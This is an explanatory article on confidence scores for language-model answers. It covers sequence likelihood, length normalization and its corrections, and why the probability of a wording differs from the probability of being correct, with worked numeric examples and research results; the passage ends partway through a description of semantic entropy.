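# Confidence scores for text written by language models: sequence likelihood, attention-weighted likelihood and calibration

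## How a language model produces an answer and a probability

A confidence score is a number assigned to a single answer from a language model, and it should be higher when that answer is more likely to be correct. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording gives little warning of a mistake. Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. With a usable score, a person can check only the doubtful answers.

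Most work on confidence scores starts from the probability of the text a language model writes, which the model already computes as it generates the text. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, describe this probability as the most commonly used confidence score, and they try to improve it by giving some words of the answer more weight than others. Their method, CSL, takes these weights from inside the model as it rereads its answer in a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct.

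### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A common word is usually a single token, while a rare name may take three or four. The rules for splitting text vary between models. Meta's LLaMA models split every number into single digits, so the year 1969 takes four tokens (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). A date can therefore contribute more separate probabilities to an answer's score than the name the question asked for.

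At each step the model computes one raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end of the answer. Every probability thus depends on the question and on all the answer tokens before it. In an answer about the Moon landing, the token "Buzz" might have a probability of 0.3, because the sentence could have gone many other ways. Once "Buzz" is in place, "Aldrin" might have 0.99.

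Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of a token's probability, called the token log-probability. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-probabilities, about −0.11 for 0.9, −0.69 for 0.5 and −4.61 for 0.01. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which quickly becomes tiny, so it is easier to add their logarithms instead. Some papers, including *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, also call the token log-probability a logit, although strictly the logit is the raw number before the softmax.

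### Greedy decoding and sampling

The answer depends on the decoding method as well as the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question gives the same answer each time. That answer may not be the most probable one overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the answer through B has probability 0.36.

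Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The program divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, and values below 1 shift probability toward the likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up with about 0.69 and 0.31. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues scored the greedy answer to each question and sampled extra answers, at a temperature of 0.5, only for the rival methods that need them.

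Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. The program then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, which means the chance of generating an answer no longer equals the probability the model computed for it. The total rescaling depends on how much probability the program discarded at each step, so it can differ between answers, and two answers with close probabilities can change places in the ranking. Lin and colleagues argue that the two probabilities stay proportional, which would preserve the ranking, but strictly this requires the same total rescaling for every answer. This matters little for their own results, because they score greedy answers.

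### Attention heads

To compute the logits, the model combines information from different places in the text. Almost all current language models do this with the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head determines how much the representation of one token draws on the tokens before it.

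For each token the head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$ itself, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing too large. The weights $a_{ij}$ on those tokens are positive and sum to 1. The head adds up the tokens' values in these proportions and passes the result on. Later tokens get a weight of zero because they have not been written yet.

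Suppose a model has just written that Armstrong landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969. At the last token, one attention head may put 0.5 of its weight on the date, 0.1 on "Moon" and 0.4 on the question and the rest of the prompt. Another head in the same layer may put nearly all its weight on the token just before. These weights describe how information flows through the model, and none of them is the probability that the answer is right. The case for CSL depends on whether they can still help to estimate that probability, which is an empirical question.

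There are many heads to choose from. Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Lin and colleagues count 1,600 in LLaMA2-13B, the 13-billion-parameter model in the second generation of Meta's LLaMA family. *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better* (2023) lists 40 layers for that model, which implies 40 heads per layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in all, for Gemma-7B, Google's open model and the third one in the CSL experiments. Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads learn different tasks and that many appear to follow the grammar or meaning of a sentence. An average over all heads therefore mixes weights related to the content of the answer with weights that serve other purposes.

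### What a user has to be able to read

Who runs the model determines how much of this process a user can see. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) groups scores by the access to the model they require.

| Access | What the user can read | Examples of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The text of the answers | Agreement among several sampled answers |
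| Gray-box | The text and the token probabilities | Sequence likelihood; TokenSAR, which weights tokens with the help of an outside model |
| White-box | The internal values as well, attention weights included | CSL; RAUQ, an attention-based score that needs no labeled data |

Scores that need only the text work with any model but take more computing time. Lin and colleagues estimate that a score based on agreement with five extra answers takes six times as much computation as generating one answer, plus up to 20 comparisons between pairs of answers. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but they are available only if the provider discloses them. Attention weights normally require running a copy of the model on the user's own machines, which is impossible if the model's owner does not release it.

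Even with such a copy, the attention weights may not be available. Touvron and colleagues saved memory in training by using attention code that never stores them, and anyone whose software uses similar code has to switch to a slower version to get them.

The line between black-box and gray-box scores is not always sharp. P(True), a well-known score, comes from asking the model whether its own answer is correct. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box, while Lin and colleagues note that such methods typically extract the model's logits for the answer options, which requires gray-box access. Both descriptions can be accurate. A plain yes or no requires only the text, but a user who wants to rank answers needs to distinguish a yes with probability 0.55 from one with probability 0.99, and the two look the same in the text.

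### Confidence in an answer and uncertainty about a question

Two quantities often go by the same name in this literature. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* follows *Generating with Confidence* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, in separating uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty is a property of the question and describes how widely the model's probability spreads over all the answers it might give, while confidence applies to one of those answers. Kang and colleagues call both "uncertainty" and distinguish a query level from a level of query–answer pairs.

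Given the request "Name a moon of Jupiter," a model may divide its probability among Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto. Its uncertainty is then high, even though all four answers are correct.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Kenya?" and puts nearly all its probability on Nairobi. The model has a single level of uncertainty for the question, which is low. A good confidence score depends on the answer as well, so it is high for "Nairobi" and low for "Mombasa".

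The Jupiter case also shows why a wide spread is weak evidence of error. Kang and colleagues distinguish spread caused by several responses being equally valid (aleatoric uncertainty) from spread caused by the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and they link hallucination to the latter. We cannot tell from a single number for the spread which of them produced it. Uncertainty measures are still useful for deciding which questions need care, but someone deciding whether to use a particular answer needs a confidence score.

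### Answering selectively

The main practical use of confidence scores is to decide whether a system should give an answer. The operator sets a threshold, and the system gives the answer if it scores above the threshold; otherwise it declines to answer or hands the question to a person. Researchers call this selective generation or abstention.

The gain depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 12 of the 20 answers with the lowest scores are wrong, withholding those 20 leaves 72 right answers out of 80 and raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. It also withholds 8 correct answers. A score unrelated to correctness would catch only about 4 of the 20 wrong answers and leave accuracy at about 80%. The best threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with a needless referral, so a hospital will set it differently from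 a quiz app.

The score in this procedure does not have to be a probability, as long as correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones. The standard measures for comparing scores, AUROC and AUARC, test this ordering. But an operator who wants to know in advance how often answers above the threshold will be wrong needs a calibrated score.

### The three question-answering datasets

Researchers need many questions with known answers to test a confidence score. Lin and colleagues, following earlier work, use three public collections of such questions. Much of the evidence on weighted likelihoods comes from tests on these collections.

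CoQA supplies a passage along with the questions. *CoQA* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports 127,000 turns from 8,000 conversations about passages from seven sources, including children's stories, school English exams, news and Reddit. The answers are free-form text. Almost half of the questions refer back to earlier turns, so a question like "Why did she leave?" can't be understood on its own. Lin and colleagues use 7,983 of the questions and put the passage and the earlier turns into the prompt. Those turns include the reference answers, so a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next.

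TriviaQA and Natural Questions test what the model has retained from training. Touvron and colleagues call this the closed-book setting, in which the model has no access to documents that contain evidence for the answer. TriviaQA began as a reading-comprehension dataset, but Lin and colleagues use a version without the documents, which has 9,960 questions after they removed duplicates. Jiang and colleagues also left out the Wikipedia passages when they tested Mistral-7B on it. A typical question is what a bothy is in Scotland, and the reference answer is "House".

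Natural Questions contributes 3,610 questions. They read like hasty search queries, in lower case and without question marks. The reference answer to one, about when a television show comes back, is a date in November 2018, so a model could reasonably give a later date and still be marked wrong.

Of the three question sets, CoQA was the easiest for the models tested and Natural Questions the hardest. Touvron and colleagues tested the original LLaMA-13B with five worked examples in the prompt, and it exactly matched a reference answer on 63.1% of TriviaQA questions and 28.1% of Natural Questions. Lin and colleagues used two other language models to judge correctness, a method that is more lenient toward unusual wording. By that standard, their three models correctly answered 91% to 93% of CoQA questions, 78% to 83% of TriviaQA questions and 47% to 56% of Natural Questions.

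On CoQA, each model gets only about 600 to 700 of nearly 8,000 answers wrong, so using a score to decide when to abstain can add at most a few points of accuracy. On Natural Questions, about half of the answers are wrong, so a good score can help far more. All three datasets call mainly for short factual answers. Kang and colleagues consider long answers more important in practice and note that researchers have studied them less.

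## Sequence likelihood and the effect of answer length

The simplest way to turn token probabilities into a score for a whole answer is to add up their logarithms. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, this sum is the sequence likelihood:

$$\mathrm{SL}(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. The sum is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to this exact wording. A value closer to zero means higher confidence.

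The usual alternative divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$\overline{\mathrm{SL}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This length-normalized likelihood is the mean token log-probability. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, equals $e$ raised to the negative of this mean. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as fair coin tosses. Perplexity falls as the mean rises, so both measures rank answers in the same order of confidence. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "perplexity" for the negative mean log-probability, without the exponential.

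### An example in which both scores fail

Suppose someone asks a model who won the football World Cup in 2022 and, separately, who won it in 2006. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 2022 World Cup | 2006 World Cup |
| Text | "Argentina emerged victorious" | "France won it" |
| Correct? | Yes | No, Italy won |
| Token probabilities | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 |
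| Sum of log-probabilities | −1.94 | −1.13 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.65 | −0.38 |

Both scores are higher for the wrong answer, so an operator who withheld the lower-scoring answer would withhold the correct one. Most of the loss in answer A comes from "emerged", where the model could just as well have written "won". Most of the loss in answer B comes from "France", the word that makes the answer wrong. Both answers have three tokens, so dividing by length can't change their order. Giving the country names more weight can change it, as a later section shows with the same numbers.

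### Why longer answers get lower sums

Every token log-probability is zero or negative, so an extra token can lower the sum but never raise it. If a model gives every token in both answers a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a sum of −0.53 and a 20-token answer has a sum of −2.11, even though the longer answer may only state the same fact in a full sentence.

Dividing by length gives −0.11 for both. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, call this version a heuristic and credit the formula to a 2021 paper by Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales. The formula is based on the assumption that the total log-probability of equally reliable answers grows in proportion to their length, so only the average per token matters.

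That assumption fits poorly when one token decides whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.95. The mean log-probability is −0.80 in a 3-token answer and −0.24 in a 12-token answer. The name is equally uncertain in both, but the extra tokens raise the mean. The 12-token answer even has a better mean than a 3-token answer with a probability of 0.75 at every step, whose mean is −0.29. The sums, −2.87 and −0.86, rank these two answers in the opposite order.

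### The case for the plain sum

Aichberger and colleagues argue that the undivided sum is more than a crude baseline. They start from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty.

Aichberger and colleagues treat an answer written by the language model in use as the outcome. Ideally, the forecast under evaluation would come from the true model, the one that matches the process behind the training data. Nobody knows that model, so they average over all possible models, weighting each by how well the training data support it. The expected penalty then splits into two parts. The first, which they identify with aleatoric uncertainty, is the penalty that the model in use incurs under its own probabilities. The second, the epistemic part, is the extra penalty from its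 disagreement with the other candidate models. Like earlier work, they keep only the first part, because the second requires averaging over every possible setting of billions of parameters.

The scoring rule determines the measure. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative log-probability of the answer, and its expected value is the entropy of the distribution over all possible answers. Estimating this entropy requires many sampled answers. Semantic entropy, a variant, groups the samples by meaning before computing the entropy.

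The zero-one rule has a penalty of 0 if the answer is the model's most likely sequence, $y^*$, and 1 if it is any other. The model writes $y^*$ with probability $p(y^* \mid x)$, so the expected penalty is

$$0 \cdot p(y^* \mid x) + 1 \cdot \bigl(1 - p(y^* \mid x)\bigr) = 1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

Ranking questions by this quantity is the same as ranking them by $-\log p(y^* \mid x)$, the negative of the sequence likelihood of $y^*$. The derivation does not divide by length. Since no one can search all possible sequences for $y^*$, Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer instead and call the score G-NLL, where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. This substitution can give the wrong value. In the earlier example, greedy decoding found an answer with probability 0.30 and missed one with 0.36, so G-NLL would be 1.20 instead of the exact value, 1.02.

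They also show that the most likely sequence is easier to estimate than the entropy. In an invented example, answers within 0.5 of the highest log-probability together hold 30% of the probability, and log-probabilities range over 20 units. By their formulas, about 10 samples from the model guarantee an estimate of the highest log-probability within 0.5, with 95% certainty. The same guarantee for the entropy takes about 3,000 samples. The entropy figure is a worst-case bound, and real distributions may need far fewer, but common practice is to draw only about ten.

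The derivation supports using the plain sum only under its premises. It covers scoring the most likely answer, but not an arbitrary sampled one. The zero-one rule also treats every other sequence as equally bad, so an answer with probability 0.4 gets the same score whether the remaining 0.6 belongs to paraphrases or to contradictory claims. The derivation also drops the epistemic part, which is the part Kang and colleagues link to hallucination. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the score identifies wrong answers.

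Aichberger and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA, an open version of Natural Questions, and SVAMP, a set of elementary math problems. They used six models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each with and without training to follow instructions. The models answered in short phrases or in full sentences. The researchers judged short phrases in two ways, by word overlap with the reference answer and with a language model, and judged full sentences only with the language model. This gave 18 combinations of model, format and judging method. For comparison, they computed entropy scores from ten sampled answers per question, at the temperature that had worked best on held-out questions.

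G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 combinations, although it needs no extra answers and the scores it was compared with need ten. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.721 for G-NLL, 0.707 for the best sampling method (a version of semantic entropy) and 0.677 for plain entropy. The gains were modest, and only five of the 13 wins were statistically significant on their own. The losses came with the instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter model and with full sentences from Falcon Mamba.

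Length normalization made G-NLL worse in all 18 combinations. AUROC fell by 0.004 to 0.015 for short phrases and by as much as 0.12 for full sentences, from 0.649 to 0.529 for the 70-billion-parameter model without instruction training. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which averaging hides the few informative low-probability tokens among the many high-probability ones. Another possible cause is that longer sentences were wrong more often, which would favor the sum because it grows with length. Comparing the sum with the mean cannot distinguish between these explanations.

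In the same experiments, however, length normalization raised the average AUROC of the entropy scores, from 0.677 to 0.689 for plain entropy and from 0.690 to 0.703 for semantic entropy. One likely reason is that these scores average over ten random answers, so a single long sample can dominate the total. The evidence against normalization therefore applies only to the likelihood of a single greedy answer.

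### When length alone predicts errors

Long mathematical solutions allow a more direct test, in which length alone is the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *TokUR* while testing their own method, which adds small random changes to a model's attention weights and measures how uncertain the next-token predictions are. They used problems from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition problems) and DeepScaleR (harder problems from several sources). The table gives AUROC for solutions by a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

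| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.690 | 0.554 | 0.538 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.737 | 0.794 | 0.826 |
| TokUR total uncertainty, mean per token | 0.709 | 0.571 | 0.562 |
| TokUR total uncertainty, sum | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Length alone, shorter counted as more confident | 0.657 | 0.763 | 0.787 |

On the two harder sets, MATH500 and DeepScaleR, token count separates right from wrong solutions far better than the mean log-probability, and almost as well as the summed log-probability. On MATH500, the sum's AUROC is only about 0.03 higher than that of token count alone. On GSM8K, the mean does better than token count, and the sum does better than both, so length and token probabilities each seem to contribute. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, switching from the mean to the sum raised AUROC from 0.554 to 0.814 on MATH500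 and from 0.528 to 0.846 on DeepScaleR.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues compare the sum of their TokUR score with the mean log-probability. On MATH500 with the smaller model, TokUR gets 0.806 and the mean log-probability gets 0.554. TokUR's lead over the summed log-probability is about 0.01, so nearly all of its apparent advantage over log-likelihood comes from not dividing by answer length.

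Summing token scores instead of averaging them can make a confidence score worse. Self-Certainty, another score in the comparison, measures how far each next-token distribution is from giving all tokens equal probability. This quantity is positive, so its sum rises with every token and longer solutions tend to score higher. On MATH500, its AUROC fell from 0.712 as a mean to 0.238 as a sum. Reversing the sum's ranking would give 0.762, practically the same as using length alone, which suggests that the sum mostly measured length.

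Long solutions fail more often because harder problems take more steps, and each step is another chance for a mistake. The prompt probably strengthened this link, since it instructed the model to solve simple problems concisely and to use a step-by-step format with headings for problems of three steps or more. Solution length therefore partly reflected how hard the problem was for the model, and a different prompt could weaken that relation.

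Zhang and colleagues do divide by length in a different task, where they use the score to weight votes among several solutions to the same problem. The problem's difficulty is the same for every solution, so differences in length are more likely to reflect style or detail.

### Correcting a score for length

UNCERTAINTY-LINE estimates how a score varies with length and subtracts that trend, so there is no need to choose between the sum and the mean. Vashurin and colleagues first measured the trend for three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on eight sets of texts for translation into English. For two of the models, they also measured it on GSM8K and on XSum, a collection of news articles to summarize.

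In every case, the negative sum, which measures uncertainty, rose with length while the negative mean fell, so dividing by length overcorrected. On XSum, the mean depended on length more than the sum did, with slopes of about −0.26 and −0.30 for the two models, compared with 0.14 and 0.05 for the sum on the same normalized scale.

The overcorrection may occur because part of an answer's uncertainty, such as the uncertainty in choosing how to begin, does not depend on its length. Dividing that part by more tokens makes a long answer look more certain than a short one.

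The correction has three steps, and a fourth for some tasks:

1. Generate answers to a set of training questions and record the uncertainty $u$ and the length $|y|$ of each.
2. Fit a straight line, $\hat{u} = \alpha|y| + \beta$, by least squares. This requires no correctness labels.
3. For a new answer, subtract the uncertainty that the line predicts for its length. The remainder, $u - \hat{u}$, is the corrected score.
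4. If quality also varies with length, fit a second line, $\hat{q} = \delta|y| + \gamma$, to quality scores on labeled examples, and use $u - \hat{u} - \hat{q}$. This restores the part of the length trend that reflects real differences in quality.

In the following invented example, the fitted line is $\hat{u} = 0.1|y| + 1$. Lower values mean more confidence in every column except length.

| Answer | Length | Negative sum | Negative mean | Predicted by the line | Corrected score |
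|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Q | 40 | 5.6 | 0.14 | 5.0 | +0.6 |
| R | 40 | 4.4 | 0.11 | 5.0 | −0.6 |

The short answer P is the most certain of the three by the sum but the least certain by the mean. The correction compares each answer with what is typical for its length, and it ranks R first, P second and Q last.

Vashurin and colleagues evaluated the method with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much average quality improves as the least confident outputs are rejected, as a share of the improvement from a perfect ranking. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In translation, correcting the sum raised PRR by 0.09 to 0.18 on average, depending on the quality measure, and correcting the mean raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The scores with the strongest length trends gained most. For Llama's translations from Finnish, with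 quality measured by the COMET metric, the correction raised the sum's PRR from 0.19 to 0.47. The mean's PRR was already 0.52 and did not change.

On GSM8K the pattern was the reverse. Accuracy fell as solutions got longer, so the researchers included the fourth step. On average, the correction did not improve the sum but improved the mean by 0.09. The uncorrected sum already gave longer solutions lower confidence, as it should for this task. The uncorrected mean gave them higher confidence, and the correction removed that error. In summarization, where longer summaries were slightly better, the gains were small, at 0.03 for the sum and 0.01 for the mean.

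One limitation of the method is that it assumes a linear trend, although fitting curves instead brought no consistent gain in translation. Another is that users must decide whether quality depends on length, and the evidence can be mixed. For translation, Vashurin and colleagues treat quality as independent of length and skip the fourth step. The slopes they report for quality against length are small, but more than half are statistically significant, and their signs differ between datasets.

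### Deciding whether to correct for length

Answer length distorts a confidence score when it depends on something unrelated to correctness. A translation is long mainly because the source sentence is long, and a chatbot's answer may be long because its instructions ask for full sentences. But when length reflects the difficulty of the question, as in the mathematical problems, it is one of the best available signals of whether the answer is correct, and removing its effect from the score discards that signal.

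An operator with labeled examples can check which case applies by using length alone as a score. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, correcting for length removes noise and loses little information. If length predicts errors well, the plain sum is a better starting point than the mean, and a more elaborate score should beat both the sum and the token count. The labels also need checking, because some methods of judging correctness favor answers of a certain length (discussed in a later section).

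Even if answer length helps predict whether an answer is correct in one setting, it may not in another. If an operator sets a threshold on the sum of token log-probabilities and later changes the prompt so that the model writes longer answers, more answers will fall below the threshold even if accuracy stays the same.

Whether to normalize by length matters less for short factual answers. Aichberger and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.015 in AUROC for short phrases, which suggests that normalization can neither hurt nor help much on questions like those in TriviaQA. The World Cup answers had the same length, and both scores still ranked them wrongly because of a single word unrelated to who won.

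## Why the probability of a wording is not the probability that the answer is right

Length does not explain why the wrong World Cup answer outscored the correct one. The cause is what the probability refers to. Lin and colleagues point out that, strictly, sequence likelihood measures how probable it is that the answer follows the question, judging by the training data. The argument against reading it as the probability of being correct has four steps:

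1. A language model predicts which text will follow the question.
2. Most answers have many wordings with the same meaning.
3. Those wordings share the probability that the model gives to the meaning.
4. A correct answer in an unusual wording can therefore score low, and a fluent wrong answer can score higher.

### Predicting text and judging answers

Step 1 is true by construction for a model trained only to predict the next token. Many models are also trained to follow instructions, which changes which text they give a high probability, but they still assign probabilities to wordings. Still, if correct answers follow questions more often than wrong ones do, a probable answer is more likely to be correct, which is why sequence likelihood predicts correctness better than chance in experiments. However, the likelihood is also higher for whatever is common in text. Holtzman, West and colleagues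 (2021) note in *Surface Form Competition* that generic replies such as "I don't know" often get a high probability.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows how much correctness depends on the question. "Messi emerged victorious in the 2022 World Cup" is a good answer to "When did Messi win the World Cup?" but a bad answer to "Which country won the World Cup in 2022?", because it names no country. The token probabilities also depend on the question. If the question contains "2022", the model can copy the year, which will probably get a high probability. But the sum of the token log-probabilities counts every token in full, whether or not it bears on the question.

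Their other example is the question "What did Neil Armstrong do on July 20, 1969?" The model answers that on July 20, 1969, Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon, a first in human history. The date only repeats the question, and Aldrin's name has little to do with what Armstrong did. Suppose the date contributes −0.9 to the sum of log-probabilities, "and Buzz Aldrin" −2.1, "landed on the Moon" −0.2 and the remaining words −1.6. The total is −4.8, but only −0.2 comes from the words that answer the question. The model was almost certain about the landing, but its answer gets a low score mainly because it could have left out the rest.

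Discounting such details is safe only if they are true or the grader ignores them. "Armstrong and Michael Collins landed on the Moon" is right about Armstrong, but Collins stayed in orbit, so a strict grader would mark the answer wrong.

### How much the wordings compete

Holtzman and colleagues call the division of probability among synonyms "surface form competition". They studied multiple-choice questions, where a common method is to pick the option with the highest probability. One question reads "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model can give much of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same as the right option but is not on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so the method may pick "puddle". When they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for the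 most populous nation in North America, it gave "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide the probability of each option $y$ by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:", without the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{question})}{p(y \mid \text{neutral phrase})}$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0008 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0005. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 80 for "whirlpool bath" and 4 for "puddle", so the rarer wording now scores higher. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, this score was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the datasets. On two sets of science questions, using it with the largest GPT-3 raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA but lowered it from 74% to 63% on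 ARC Easy.

To isolate the effect of competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions about cause and effect. They scored "the bar closed" as a continuation of "It was 3 AM so", rather than "it was 3 AM" as a continuation of "The bar closed because". The model then scores the same text for every option, so the options cannot compete. In the original direction, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, a 55-fold difference in probability between two equally good explanations. In the reversed direction, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either explanation.

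This example supports step 3, but the accuracy figures from the same experiment are less convincing. If competition were the main source of error, plain probability should do better on the reversed questions. It did better for four of the eight models, equally well for one and worse for three, including the largest, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. They add up the probabilities of the listed options and treat whatever is left as probability that synonyms might hold. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 could lift "puddle" to 0.45 at most, so the choice would stand. In general, competition cannot change the prediction if

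$$1 - \sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid x) < p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(y_2 \mid x)$$

where $\ell$ runs over the options, $\hat{y}$ is the most probable option and $y_2$ the runner-up. With the options in the prompt and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-trained models on three datasets. Moving more probability onto the options did not always raise accuracy either, and for some models accuracy fell substantially.

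The amount of competition between wordings therefore varies, and the prompt can remove most of it when there is a fixed list of options. Open questions have no such list, although worked examples with short answers probably reduce the variety of wordings. Using confidence scores is also harder than answering multiple choice questions, because the scores are used to rank answers to different questions. Suppose a model gives the correct meaning a probability of 0.9 on one question, split into 0.5 for "Paris" and 0.4 for "It's Paris". On another question it gives a wrong name 0.6 in a single wording. "Paris" is still the top answer to its own question, but it ranks below the wrong name.

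*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tests this more directly. It reports that, before a calibration step that links words to meanings, the entropy of a model's raw word probabilities has almost no correlation with the uncertainty that the paper's method is designed to recover. The finding comes from one experimental design, and the question-answering results described earlier show that raw probabilities can be informative in other settings.

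### Four causes of a low probability

The exact wording of an answer can have a low probability for at least four reasons. Suppose each answer in this table has a probability of 0.25.

| Cause | Question | Answer | Why not higher? | Is the answer in doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording | Who won the 2022 World Cup? | "Argentina emerged victorious" | "Won" was more usual | No |
| Irrelevant detail | What did Armstrong do on July 20, 1969? | "He and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon" | The model could have left out Aldrin | No, if the detail is true |
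| Several valid answers | When did the Philadelphia Eagles last win the Super Bowl? (asked in 2023) | "2018" | "2017" is also defensible | No |
| Lack of knowledge | What is the target of the cancer drug sotorasib? | "KRAS G12D" | The model also gives "KRAS G12C", the correct answer | Yes |

The Super Bowl question comes from *Generating with Confidence*. The Eagles won the game in February 2018, but it was part of the 2017 season. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the drug question to illustrate confabulation, its term for a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

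All four answers have the same sequence likelihood, but only the last one is wrong. Giving more weight to the tokens that matter, as later sections describe, can help with odd wording and irrelevant detail. This weighting cannot distinguish a question with two good answers from one the model has little information about, because in both cases the uncertainty is in the words that answer the question.

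Questions with a random answer are an extreme case. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to roll a die, flip a coin, pick a card and do seven similar tasks, and compared the probability of each response with its theoretical value. They accepted every response as valid, although DeepSeek-Chat sometimes gave only part of one, such as a roulette number without its color, but the probabilities were far from the theoretical values. Both models rolled a 4 in all ten attempts. GPT-4.1 gave its roll an average probability of 0.96, while the theoretical value is 0.167. Asking for a fair die lowered GPT-4.1's average only to 0.92 and raised DeepSeek-Chat's from 0.3 to 0.59.

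The right confidence in "4" depends on what counts as correct. If any legal roll counts, the right confidence is 1, and GPT-4.1's probability of 0.96 is close. But a model that simulated a die properly would give each face a probability of 0.167. A system that withheld answers with probabilities below 0.5 would then withhold every roll, although all of them are valid, because the probability of producing a particular response is not the probability that the response is acceptable.

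### Semantic entropy

An obvious remedy for competing wordings is to add up their probabilities. Nobody can list every way of phrasing an answer, so Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, work with a sample. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record their probabilities.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A smaller language model trained to recognize entailment decides this. It sees the question with each answer, so that "Paris" can count as a full statement.
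3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

In symbols, with $c$ for a group and $s$ for an answer in it,

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

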